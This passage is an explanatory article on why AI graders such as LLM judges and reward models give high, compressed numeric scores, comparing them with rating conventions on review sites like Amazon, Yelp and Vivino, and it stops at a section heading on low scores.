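# How Review-Site Rating Conventions Shape the Numeric Scores of AI Graders

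## How an AI grader produces a number

An AI grader is a language model that assigns a numeric score to a piece of text. Researchers and companies use AI graders to mark chatbot answers, essays and journal articles, and to guide the training of other models, mostly because human marking is slow and costly. Some graders are LLM judges, which are general-purpose large language models (LLMs) that a user prompts to score or compare texts. Others are reward models, which developers train specifically to output a number for the quality of a response.

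AI graders are known for scores that often run high, cluster on a few values, and shift when the scale changes. Star ratings on review sites look much the same, with averages that tend to sit near the top of the scale. Each site or community has its own rating convention, a shared understanding of what a given number means, and language models learn from text that includes a great many reviews. Despite the resemblance, it is hard to establish whether the graders' habits come from reviewers, partly because several steps in producing a score can raise or lower it.

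### Pretraining and post-training

A language model works on tokens, short strings of characters such as a word, part of a word or a digit. In pretraining, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal weights to make it better at predicting the next token. The resulting base model can continue a text, but *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that such a model treats an instruction as more text to complete. In post-training, developers then train the model on instructions with good answers, on people's preferences between answers and, more recently, on problems whose answers a program can check.

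Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how a base model and a post-trained model continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, the post-trained model, gives two sentences about Bush and his terms in office and stops.

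Post-training usually involves far less text than pretraining. For SmolLM3, a small open model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 8 trillion tokens for the main pretraining stage, 3.2 trillion for later pretraining stages, and 37.5 billion for post-training, a ratio of about 300 to 1. But the amount of text is a poor guide to its influence, and Lambert argues against the idea that post-training only adjusts a model's style. Online reviews reach a model mainly through pretraining, but the model learns to treat "score this from 1 to 10" as a request for a number in post-training, so either stage could set the level of the scores.

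### One request from start to finish

Direct scoring means giving one item a number on a stated scale, without comparing it with another item. For *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) had ChatGPT 4o-mini score 96,800 journal articles in April 2025 from their titles and abstracts. The scale came from the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national assessment of university research, which gives one star for nationally relevant work, two for internationally relevant, three for internationally excellent and four for world leading. The model received a lightly edited version of the page and a half of guidance that the human assessors had used, then a short prompt asking for one of the four scores and nothing else.

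From there the process is mechanical. The model turns everything in the prompt into tokens and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation for the following position. For one article the reply was "Score: 3" and a star, which took five tokens: the word "Score", a colon, a space, the digit, and the star with its line breaks. Only the fourth token carries the judgement. At that position the model gave these probabilities to the possible score tokens:

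| Score token | Probability |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00005 |
| 3 | 0.9968 |
| 2 | 0.0032 |
| 1 | not among the five likeliest tokens, so counted as 0 |

The software can take the most likely token, which gives 3. It can also draw a token at random according to the probabilities, which nearly always gives 3 and gives 2 about once in 300 tries. Or the researcher can ignore the printed digit and average the scores, weighting each by its probability: 4 × 0.00005 + 3 × 0.9968 + 2 × 0.0032 = 2.997.

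The three readings hardly differ here, but they can differ more. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which uses GPT-4o to score answers from 0 to 100, gives an example with 60% of the probability on 30 and 40% on 40. The most likely token is 30, but the weighted average is 34, a number to which the model gave no probability. The printed digit can also stay the same while the probabilities change. When Thelwall and Yang sent one article to ChatGPT 4o-mini five times, it printed a 3 every time, but the probability of a 4 ranged from 8% to 18%.

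These probabilities came close to the actual spread of scores when the researchers repeated a request. Asking the model to write out its own percentages did not work. More than half of the replies gave the same list (10% for one star, 20% for two, 40% for three and 30% for four), yet over 90% of the scores that the model gave those same articles were threes. The written percentages therefore look more like a stock pattern than an estimate.

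How a model writes out its score affects what a researcher can recover. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) chose a scale of 1 to 9 in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* because some models split a two-digit number into two tokens, so no single position holds the whole score. The score also may not come first in the reply. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* that three Qwen3 models, when judging between two answers, opened with something other than the verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. In those cases, forcing a reading from the first token mostly returned whichever answer the prompt had shown first.

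Reasoning before the score changes the score probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 9 with and without a brief explanation beforehand. On one benchmark, with scores rescaled to 0–1, the average standard deviation of the score distribution was 0.103 without the explanation and 0.039 with it. They think this is because the score follows from the one line of reasoning the model has already written, so most of the uncertainty is gone before it produces the score.

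### Reward models have no stated scale

A standard reward model computes its score instead of writing it in digits. Developers add a small final layer to a language model, and this layer outputs a single number. *CRISP* (2026), which builds two reward models on Qwen3, writes the calculation as r = w·h + b, where h is the list of numbers that represents the text after the model has processed the last token. The weights w and the constant b are set in training. The score is continuous, with no upper or lower limit, and no prompt defines 10 as excellent.

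What gives the number any meaning is the training data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt with a label for the better one. Most reward models learn from these pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(first response preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Training adjusts the weights to make the preferences people expressed as probable as possible. If two responses score 2.0 and 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the formula gives the first an 82% chance of being preferred. Adding 100 to both scores leaves that chance unchanged, so the level of the scores is arbitrary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against treating a single reward as the probability that a response is correct. The team behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, had to choose a zero point, and shifted the rewards so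 that answers written by their human labellers averaged 0 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The arbitrary level does no harm for many uses. Sun (2024) argues in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly to be useful for improving another model.

A reviewer's habit of giving five stars to anything acceptable cannot appear as a high score in this kind of reward model, because its scores have meaning only relative to one another. The habit could enter through the labels, but much of it would be lost even there. When annotators rate responses on a scale, Lambert reports, the most common practice is to keep only which response was rated higher. Outcome reward models, which developers use for tasks such as mathematics, are different. They learn from answers marked right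 or wrong and output the probability that an answer is correct.

### Scoring one text or comparing two

LLM judges can also compare items in pairs, choosing the better of two instead of scoring each on a scale. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested both methods with GPT-4 in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early systematic study of LLM judges. Excluding ties, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts on first-turn answers agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Its direct scores also reached 85% agreement when the researchers counted the higher-scored answer as the winner, but they produced more ties.

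Direct scoring is much cheaper at scale. A hundred texts need a hundred scores, whereas comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons, or 9,900 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The second order is worth paying for because a judge's choice can depend on which answer comes first. When two very similar answers swapped positions, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24%. Those models are long out of date, but it is still sensible to ask twice and treat a contradiction as a tie.

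Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had the August 2025 version of GPT-5 score chatbot answers from 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 of the available values. On 7,000 pairs, direct scoring produced a tie 59.8% of the time, while pairwise comparison did so 3.9% of the time. Where the scores tied but the reference labels preferred one answer, pairwise comparison nearly always produced a winner, with 78.5% accuracy. So the model could often tell the answers apart, but the difference was lost when it had to give each one a number.

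A comparison can also produce a winner when the answers differ little. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports average gaps of only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale when GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored pairs of answers directly. When asked to compare the answers, the same models still picked winners, and on many questions with almost no score gap, the winner changed from one run to the next.

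### Right order, wrong level

Suppose five answers have trusted reference scores on a scale of 1 to 10, and two graders score them again.

| Answer | Reference | Grader X | Grader Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| E | 8 | 10 | 9 |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which a grader ranks the better item above the worse one, so it measures only order. Five answers make ten pairs. Grader X gets every score wrong but ranks all ten pairs correctly, for 100%. Grader Y ranks six correctly and ties the other four, which gives it 80% if a tie earns half a point, as in the work of Wang and colleagues.

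Rank correlation also ignores the overall level of the scores. The usual version, Spearman's ρ, replaces each score with its rank. When there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means they are exactly reversed. Grader X gets 1. Grader Y, whose tied answers share an average rank, gets about 0.87, which most researchers would consider a strong result for a grader that gives only two different scores.

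Calibration is how closely the level of a grader's scores matches the trusted reference. Grader X is poorly calibrated, with an average of 8.0 against the reference's 4.8. Subtracting 3.2 from every score would correct the average but not the individual scores, because Grader X also puts A and E four points apart instead of six. Someone who only wants the best of the five answers can still rely on Grader X, but its scores are a problem for anyone who applies a cut-off, a fixed score above which an item passes. With a cut-off of 7, one answer passes on the reference scores, three pass on Grader X's and all five pass on Grader Y's.

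Real graders can also order items much as people do but give them different scores. Licht and colleagues had several models rate how negative American campaign advertisements were, and compared the ratings with a scale built from human comparisons. Without worked examples in the prompt, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B ordered the advertisements almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.89. But Llama's typical error was more than twice as large, at 0.29 against 0.13 on scores that run from 0 to 1. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) describes a judge whose ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77 with a human's, but whose gap between the two kinds of code under test was 2.8 times as large as the human's. That comparison rests on one rater and 20 pairs, and the human's ratings may be the inaccurate ones.

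Many studies of AI graders report only how well the scores rank the items, sometimes for good reason. Thelwall and Yang did so because ChatGPT 4o-mini's scores had a narrower range than the experts' and a different average, which made a direct check of accuracy pointless. But ranking measures can't reveal a rating convention, because a grader that treated 7 out of 10 as mediocre could still have perfect rank correlation and pairwise accuracy. Finding out whether a model trained on many star ratings scores as reviewers do requires looking at the scores themselves, at how high they are and where they cluster.

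## What star ratings mean on review sites

Review sites define very little of what their star ratings mean. In 2005 Amazon labelled one star "least satisfied" and five stars "most satisfied", and users largely worked out the rest from other ratings. The resulting conventions can differ greatly from the labels. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, note that on Uber and Lyft anything below five stars counts as bad feedback, and cite a study in which nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017 received five stars. On Yelp, four stars is the most common score for a restaurant and suggests that it is doing fine, whereas four stars for a driver probably means the passenger was unhappy with something.

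A rating also depends on more than the quality of the thing rated. In *Online Reviews*, Bondi and Rossi break a rating down into the quality of the experience, the customer's expectations, the context, strategic distortion, personal taste, and the decision to write a review at all. That decision explains much of the pattern in star ratings.

### The J-shaped distribution

On many sites, a chart of the ratings looks like a J, with a tall column at five stars, a shorter one at one star and little in between. For *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007) collected about 4.25 million Amazon ratings of books, DVDs and videos in 2005. Books averaged 4.02 stars, DVDs 4.19 and videos 3.99, and 72% to 78% of the ratings in each category were four or five stars.

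They also give a rough breakdown, with over half of the ratings at five stars, 20% at one star and 10% at each level in between. Those shares would put the average near 3.6, well below the reported averages, so the true share of one-star ratings was probably smaller. The overall shape is still clear. Among products with at least 20 reviews, more than 90% in each category had more five-star ratings than one-star ratings, and a statistical test ruled out a single peak for about 90% of products.

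Even for Amazon products that averaged three stars, ratings clustered at the high and low ends. A three-star average usually meant that many buyers loved the product and others hated it, rather than that they agreed it was mediocre. *Overcoming the J-Shaped Distribution of Product Reviews* (2009) therefore argues that the average is a poor measure of quality.

### Who buys, and who bothers to review

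Hu and colleagues attribute the J-shaped distribution of ratings to two kinds of self-selection. One is purchasing bias, in which people mostly buy what they expect to like, so those who would have disliked a product seldom review it. The other is under-reporting bias, in which buyers with strong feelings are more likely to post a review than buyers who thought the product was all right.

An invented example shows how the two work together. Suppose 1,000 people would give an album the ratings in the second column below. The less they would like it, the less likely they are to buy it. Half of the buyers who love or hate it write a review, but only 5% of other buyers do.

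| Stars | Everyone | Buyers | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 4 | 200 | 180 | 9 |
| 3 | 400 | 240 | 12 |
| 2 | 200 | 80 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Average | 3.00 | 3.34 | 3.68 |

Most people think the album is average, but 53% of the reviews give it five stars and 21% give it one, even though every reviewer rated it honestly. Under-reporting by people with moderate opinions would not have moved the average from 3 on its own, because as many people hated the album as loved it. It raised the average only because most of the people who hated the album never bought it.

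Two other possible explanations were that people's tastes really are polarised and that reviewers exaggerate. To test these, the researchers gave 66 students a randomly chosen music CD, *Mr. A-Z*, and asked them to rate it on a website that resembled Amazon's. Sixty did. Only 3% gave it five stars and 7% gave it one, whereas on Amazon almost half of the ratings were five stars and 17% were one. The students' average was 3.12, compared with 3.54 on Amazon. Students who felt more strongly about their rating tended to be more willing to post it on Amazon (a correlation of 0.62).

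This is decent evidence against polarised tastes, though it comes from a single CD. The experiment can't show how much each bias matters because it removed both at once. The students had neither chosen the CD nor decided whether to rate it.

A study by Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl covers over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms, including Amazon, Yelp and Expedia. Columbia Business School, where Netzer teaches, reports that most of the reviews were extreme and predominantly positive. The researchers measured the share of ratings at the two ends of each scale. On a five-star scale, that share would be 40% if people used every rating equally. More than two-thirds of the platforms exceeded 40%, but the beer site RateBeer, the film site MovieLens and Netflix were below 30%. Almost every platform leaned towards positive ratings.

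Ratings were less extreme on platforms where each member reviewed many things, as we would expect if occasional reviewers mostly write to praise or complain. To test this directly, the researchers asked some students to rate the last restaurant they had visited and others to rate the one they would be most likely to review. The first group's ratings clustered at four stars, and the second group's at the two ends of the scale. Purchasing bias can't explain this difference, because both groups had chosen their own restaurants, but it may help explain why the first group's ratings clustered at four stars rather than three.

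### High ratings and rising ratings

A site's ratings can stay high for years without rising. Filippas and colleagues use "reputation inflation" to mean a rise in ratings that does not come from greater satisfaction. Measuring it requires a second indicator of satisfaction, preferably one less prone to inflation.

In *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market*, Janssen and Ribar (2025) analysed about 5.45 million English-language reviews from Vivino, a wine marketplace where users give one to five stars, and trained a model to predict the star rating from the text alone. The average rating rose from 3.67 in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, while the predicted rating stayed at about 3.77, so users were giving more stars to wines they described in much the same way.

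The rise is modest, but it also occurred among experts, whom Janssen and Ribar identified by measures such as follower count. Janssen says in *More High-Star Ratings in Product Reviews*, a summary from ZEW, the German research institute where she works, that they had expected experts to resist the trend. Experts gave slightly lower ratings overall, but their average rose by 0.20 stars over the period, compared with 0.15 for everyone else.

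Filippas and colleagues found a much larger rise on an online labour market where employers hire freelancers. The average rating rose from 3.74 in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings grew from 33% to 85%. Employers' written comments also became more positive, so part of the rise was probably real, but the researchers estimated that more than half of the rise was inflation. Employers who called a freelancer's work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

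The labour market also ran a trial that helps to explain why. Alongside the public rating, it asked employers whether they would hire the freelancer again, and promised not to show the answer to freelancers or other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", yet fewer than 4% of public ratings were three stars or lower. Of the employers who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. Private ratings fell over the same contracts while public ratings rose.

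After ten months the platform began showing future employers each freelancer's average private rating. It released the ratings in batches, so freelancers generally could not tell who had given which rating. Private ratings started to rise immediately, but the written comments changed little. Employers had little reason to fear retaliation, so the researchers conclude that many did not want to harm a freelancer's prospects.

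This reluctance can push ratings up year after year. Once most freelancers have five stars, getting a four makes it harder to find work. Mildly disappointed employers then give five, which makes fours even rarer and more damaging. The researchers also found rising ratings in four other marketplaces where individuals deal with each other. They expect less inflation where the rater has no personal contact with the seller, as with products on Amazon.

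Ratings do not rise everywhere. Potamias (2012), in *The warm-start bias of Yelp ratings*, looked at 7,426 businesses and found that the first review averaged 4.1 stars and the twentieth 3.69. He suggests that a new business at first attracts a small and possibly favourable audience. His figures follow the order of each business's reviews, not calendar years, so average ratings across Yelp could still have risen over the same period.

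### Herding

Most reviewers can see earlier ratings before they give their own. In *The Problem With Online Ratings*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Sinan Aral, who studies social influence, describes going to Yelp to give a New York restaurant three stars. He saw a glowing five-star review next to the rating box and gave the restaurant four.

Aral, Muchnik and Taylor tested this kind of influence in a randomized experiment on a social news site, where users vote items up or down. They controlled the first vote on an item and then watched how later users voted. Sterner (2026) reports in *Biases in online reputation systems*, a survey of the research, that an initial up-vote increased the probability of further up-votes by 32%. That is a relative increase, so a 50% chance would become 66%.

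An initial down-vote had a weaker effect because it led to more up-votes as well as more down-votes, and these partly cancelled out. Herding on this site therefore raised scores more than it lowered them. The size of the effect varied with the type of content, and these were votes on a news site, so the 32% should not be applied to star ratings. Studies of review sites find similar influence, however. On Tripadvisor, ratings correlate with the reviews displayed most prominently, although Sterner reports that the correlation is negligible by the third visible review.

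Herding, in which each reviewer partly follows earlier ratings, is harder to correct than ordinary disagreement. Independent errors tend to cancel out as the number of ratings grows, but with herding an early error can persist, and a thousand ratings contain less information than a thousand independent ones would. Sites can reduce the problem by hiding earlier reviews until a person has submitted a rating, though some people will remember reviews they read before buying.

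### The same number on different sites

Restaurant ratings in Japan follow a stricter convention. Diners commonly consider a restaurant very good if it scores 3.5 on Tabelog, a large Japanese review site, whereas people choosing a restaurant on Google Maps may look for something closer to 4.5. This comparison is a rule of thumb, not a measured conversion rate, and it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from reviewers and how much from the way each site calculates its scores.

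The way a site calculates its ratings can affect what customers do. *The Consequences of Rating Inflation on Platforms*, by Aziz, Li and Telang, studies an Asian food delivery platform whose original scores were so compressed that 35 of the 48 restaurants in one neighbourhood had between 4.1 and 4.3 stars. To make the scores more useful, the platform had lowered them and spread them out, which left the average restaurant in the study at 3.53. In 2017 the researchers had the platform restore the old, higher scores in one neighbourhood. Customers there ordered more but became less willing to try restaurants that were new to them. The restaurants were the same, so customers evidently did not fully discount the higher scores.

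Longer scales have conventions too. A seller's score on eBay is the percentage of feedback that is positive, so it can range from 0 to 100. In figures that Filippas and colleagues cite, the median seller has 100%, and a seller at the tenth percentile has 98.21%. A score of 98%, which would be excellent in most exams, therefore puts an eBay seller in the bottom tenth.

Wine critics often use a 100-point scale, which sometimes appears on sites that use stars. One Vivino review that Janssen and Ribar quote describes a wine as fruity, with citrus and minerals, and ends with 87. On the version of the scale that the American critic Robert Parker popularized, scores start at 50 and the 80s run from barely above average to very good, so an 87 is moderate praise. A language model trained on Vivino reviews would learn from pages that contain both stars and 100-point scores.

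Reviewers on a single site also differ. Stoikov, Borzillo and Raub studied 4.7 million Yelp restaurant reviews in *Picky Eaters Make for Better Raters* (2024). Users with fewer than five ratings mostly gave five stars, with a second large peak at one star. Users with five or more ratings most often gave four stars. The strictest quarter of these regular users averaged below 3.38 stars and used all five levels almost equally, while the most lenient quarter averaged above 4.33 and overwhelmingly gave fives.

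A four from a strict user therefore means something different from a four from a lenient one. The strict users were also better at predicting which restaurants would end up with 4.5 stars or more, presumably because someone who gives nearly everything five stars reveals little about which restaurants stand out.

Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl compared frequent and occasional Yelp reviewers of the same restaurants. Occasional reviewers gave one or five stars in 56.5% of their ratings, and frequent reviewers did so in 36.1%. But at about 63% of the restaurants, the frequent reviewers' ratings leaned further towards the positive side. So a generous convention doesn't require a J-shaped distribution, and a model could in principle learn one without the other.

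### What a grader would do if it had copied reviewers

Several causes of these habits can't act on an AI grader directly. It does not choose what to buy, and it scores whatever text it receives instead of only the things it feels strongly about. It could still reproduce the patterns that these causes leave in written reviews. Some of the following traits could also come from post-training, so no single one would settle the matter, but a grader that had copied review sites would probably show most of them:

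- It would give middling work a score well above the midpoint. An average of four on a scale of one to five is three-quarters of the way up, which corresponds to 7.75 on a scale of 1 to 10.
- On a five-point scale it would give many fives, some ones and few scores in between. If it had learned mainly from regular Yelp users, it would favour fours instead.
- Its comments would sometimes be more critical than its scores, as when an employer calls work "terrible" and gives it two stars.
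- It would be more generous when a low score could hurt a particular person, such as a freelancer or a driver, than when it was rating a product of similar quality.
- Its scores would change with the site or community that the prompt mentions, and perhaps with the language, so that a request in Japanese might produce lower restaurant scores than the same request in English.
- A score already in the prompt would pull its own score towards it, an effect called anchoring, and a high number might pull harder than a low one.

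## When high scores are inflated and when they are deserved

Scores are inflated if they are higher than trusted reference scores for the same items on the same scale. For one item, the inflation is the grader's score minus the reference score. For a set of items, it is the average of those differences, which many papers call the bias. Inflation in this sense is a gap at one moment, unlike reputation inflation on review sites, which is a rise in scores over time.

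A high average doesn't show whether a grader's scores are inflated unless there are reference scores for the same items. Suppose a grader gives a batch of chatbot answers an average of 8.5 out of 10. The answers may well be good, since developers mostly test chatbots that already work. This selection can raise the average even when every score is fair, as purchasing bias does on review sites. Human scores for a different batch don't help, because that batch may be better or worse.

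The reference scores also have to be trustworthy, which is often the hardest condition to meet. Nobody knows the true score of an essay or a conference paper, so researchers usually rely on human scores, which reflect people's own rating conventions. If an AI grader's scores look inflated next to those of teachers or reviewers, this shows only that the grader is more generous than they are.

### Level and slope

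A simple model separates two ways in which scores can go wrong:

score = a + b × quality + noise

Here quality is the reference score, and noise is error that averages to zero. The slope b is how many points the score rises when quality rises by one. A perfect grader has a = 0, b = 1 and no noise. If a is higher and b stays at 1, every score goes up by the same amount, which is leniency. If b is below 1, differences in quality produce smaller differences in score, which is compression.

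Two invented graders show why the distinction matters. Both score the same five items on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Quality | Lenient grader (a = 1, b = 1) | Error | Compressing grader (a = 3.5, b = 0.5) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +1 | 4 | +3 |
| 3 | 4 | +1 | 5 | +2 |
| 5 | 6 | +1 | 6 | +1 |
| 7 | 8 | +1 | 7 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | +1 | 8 | −1 |
| Average: 5 | 6 | +1 | 6 | +1 |

Both graders' averages are inflated by one point. Subtracting a point from every score would correct all of the lenient grader's scores, but the compressing grader's would still be two points too high on the worst item and two points too low on the best.

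When a grader compresses its scores, whether they are too high or too low on average depends on the items. The score equals the quality at a / (1 − b), which is 7 for the compressing grader, so this grader overrates everything below 7 and underrates everything above. Its scores average 2.5 points too high on the two worst items and half a point too low on the two best. A researcher would call it lenient after testing it on weak work but might call it harsh after testing it on strong work.

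For the same reason, the intercept a is a misleading measure of leniency when the slope is below 1. Comparing scores at the midpoint of the scale, here 5.5, is fairer. The compressing grader gives an item at the midpoint 3.5 + 0.5 × 5.5 = 6.25, so it is lenient by 0.75 points. The rest of a offsets the flatter slope.

Many studies publish averages and spreads without a fitted slope, but the spread still limits how large the slope b can be. Under this model, the variance of the scores is b² times the variance of quality, plus the variance of the noise, so b can't be larger than the standard deviation of the scores divided by the standard deviation of the reference.

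Noise in the reference scores makes the measured slope too low, even for a good grader. If reviewers happen to give a paper an unusually high score, a second panel would probably give it a lower one. An AI grader that also scores it lower may look harsh or compressed only because the first panel's score was too high by chance.

### Reviews of research papers

Peer review provides human scores to compare with AI scores for the same papers, because the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS publish many of their reviewers' ratings. In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) had five models review 1,000 of the conferences' papers from 2021 to 2025 and compared their ratings with the human reviewers'. The table shows the results for the longer of two prompts. It omits the few ratings of 9 or 10, and its averages are calculated from the published shares.

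| Reviewer | 5 or lower | 6 | 7 or 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 50% | 28% | 21% | 5.4 |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 32% | 24% | 5.5 |
| OpenReviewer | 46% | 30% | 24% | 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11% | 37% | 52% | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 6% | 71% | 6.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17% | 18% | 63% | 6.8 |

Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen gave many more 7s and 8s and many fewer middle scores than human reviewers did, inflating the average by more than a point. GPT-5 and OpenReviewer, a small model trained on real reviews, came within about 0.1 of the human average. These figures are approximate because the conferences changed their scales over the years. NeurIPS used 1 to 6 in 2025, for example, though that year supplied only about a tenth of the human reviews.

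The shorter prompt led most of the models to give higher scores. DeepSeek gave 93% of the papers an 8, and Qwen gave 88% an 8 or a 9. Only GPT-5 rated the papers consistently under both prompts. For the other models, agreement between the two sets of ratings was near zero or negative, so their scores depended more on the prompt's wording than on the paper.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) report in *GUIDE* that AI scores for 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 were higher than the human ratings and varied much less. The human ratings averaged 5.13 with a variance of 1.46, while GPT-4o-mini's scores averaged 6.40 with a variance of 0.10. The standard deviations are 1.21 and 0.32, so the slope of GPT-4o-mini's scores against the human ratings can't have been above about 0.26. DeepSeek-R1's scores averaged 6.04 with a variance of 0.19.

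GPT-4o-mini wrote advice on a summary of each paper, and a small classifier turned that advice into these ratings. The inflation could come from favourable advice, from the classifier or from both. Liu and colleagues did observe that untuned models mostly offered general praise. The ratings still carried information about quality. The conference had accepted 47.7% of the papers ranked in the top 30% on GPT-4o-mini's advice, compared with 31.9% of all the papers in the test.

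Newer models also differ from one another. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, gave three of them 300 papers from ICLR 2026. The conference had rejected 100, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for talks, which it reserves for a small share of accepted papers. The models could rate each paper 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. The table shows median ratings. The human medians are based on each paper's average rating.

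| Decision | Human reviewers | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4.0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Poster | 5.33 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Talk | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Gemini gave higher scores than the human reviewers in all three groups (rejected papers, posters and papers chosen for talks). GPT-5.4 and Claude did not differ significantly from the reviewers on rejected papers and posters, but scored the talk papers lower. This is only weak evidence of harshness, because the conference chose the talks partly on these same reviewers' high ratings, and a second human panel would probably have rated those papers lower too. Gemini's higher scores are harder to attribute to selection because they appeared in all three groups.

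### Relevance labels in search

Search engine developers increasingly use language models to label how well a passage answers a query. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on two standard collections. Trained assessors had labelled the passages from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Depending on the model and collection, 45% to 67% of the models' labels were too high and only 5% to 12% were too low. The average inflation was 0.46 to 0.90 points, which is large for a scale that spans only three points.

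The models rarely gave an irrelevant passage a 3, but they often gave it a 1 or a 2. This could be leniency, but compression of scores toward the middle of the scale would look similar. If people labelled a passage 0, a grader's label can only be right or too high, so a grader that avoids the bottom of the scale will inflate the average for any collection with many irrelevant passages.

The inflation remained when the models could choose only between relevant and not relevant, but its size varied widely. On the 2020 collection, Gemma-3-4B overrated 45% of passages and underrated 2%. On the 2019 collection, Llama-3.2-3B overrated 19% and underrated 11%, so most of its errors cancelled out. The labels also partly reflected something other than relevance, since all four models tended to give lower labels to shortened passages that kept the original meaning.

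### Ratings of people

In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) found a way to detect inflation without a human score for each item. They had GPT-5-mini rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The prompt named the executive and the company but gave no information about results. On an ordinary scale from 1 ("unsatisfactory") to 5 ("outstanding"), 60.6% of the executives received a 3, 36.8% a 4 and none a 1. These ratings alone don't prove leniency, because executives of such companies may be unusually good at their jobs.

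Another version of the prompt defined the scores by rank, so that 5 meant the best 20% of S&P 500 chief executives and 1 the worst 20%. A fifth of the executives then belong at each score, so the correct average is 3.

| Score | Correct share | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 13.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 33.6% |
| 3 | 20% | 49.3% |
| 2 | 20% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.2% |

GPT-5-mini's scores averaged 3.57, which was too high by more than half a point. They were also compressed, with a standard deviation of about 0.77 instead of the 1.41 that the correct shares would give. Rating five executives in one prompt spread the scores out a little, but the average rose further and the model placed only 0.8% of executives in the bottom fifth. Human managers also avoid low scores. In ten sets of workplace ratings that Rilke and Sliwka collected from earlier research, at most 2% of employees received the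 lowest score.

They then tested job applications, for which they could set the quality themselves. One instance of GPT-5-mini wrote applications at five levels of quality, and another rated them without knowing the levels. For applications rated one at a time on the ordinary scale, the fitted line was:

rating = 1.54 + 0.73 × quality

An application from the lowest level would get about 2.3 and one from the middle level about 3.7. The line meets the line of perfect agreement at 5.6, above the top of the scale, so the scores it gives are too high at every level. But part of the gap may come from the model that wrote the applications, which may produce a merely poor one when told to produce a terrible one.

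The leniency disappeared when GPT-5-mini had measured performance to go on. In an earlier experiment, online workers had typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, ten on each page. A rater saw how many images a worker got right on one random page, along with the average for all workers (42.5%) and the standard deviation. The rater then had to estimate the worker's percentage over all ten pages. GPT-5-mini's ratings closely followed a straight line:

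rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × percentage correct on the page

A worker with 30% on the page received about 36, and a worker with 90% received about 67. These scores span a narrower range than the page results, but they are close to the best possible estimates because one page is limited evidence about ten, and a worker with 90% on it was probably a little lucky. The line crosses perfect agreement, where the score equals the page result, at 20.2 / (1 − 0.525) = 42.5, which is exactly the workers' average.

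A grader with little information should give scores that vary less than the true quality does, so some compression is sensible. Uncertainty doesn't justify leniency in the same way, because good estimates still average out to the true average. In the paper ratings that Liu and colleagues report, the high average is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than the tiny variance. But a grader can pull its estimates towards the right average only if it has an accurate figure for that average. GPT-5-mini had one for the typists, whereas graders of essays or chatbot answers usually have to guess.

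People with the same information about a typist rated the same page 9.7 points higher when they knew that the rating would set the typist's bonus. GPT-5-mini's ratings changed by less than 0.1 points when the prompt mentioned the bonus, so in this task it did not reproduce the inflation that comes from people's reluctance to hurt a freelancer's prospects.

### Scores that are too low

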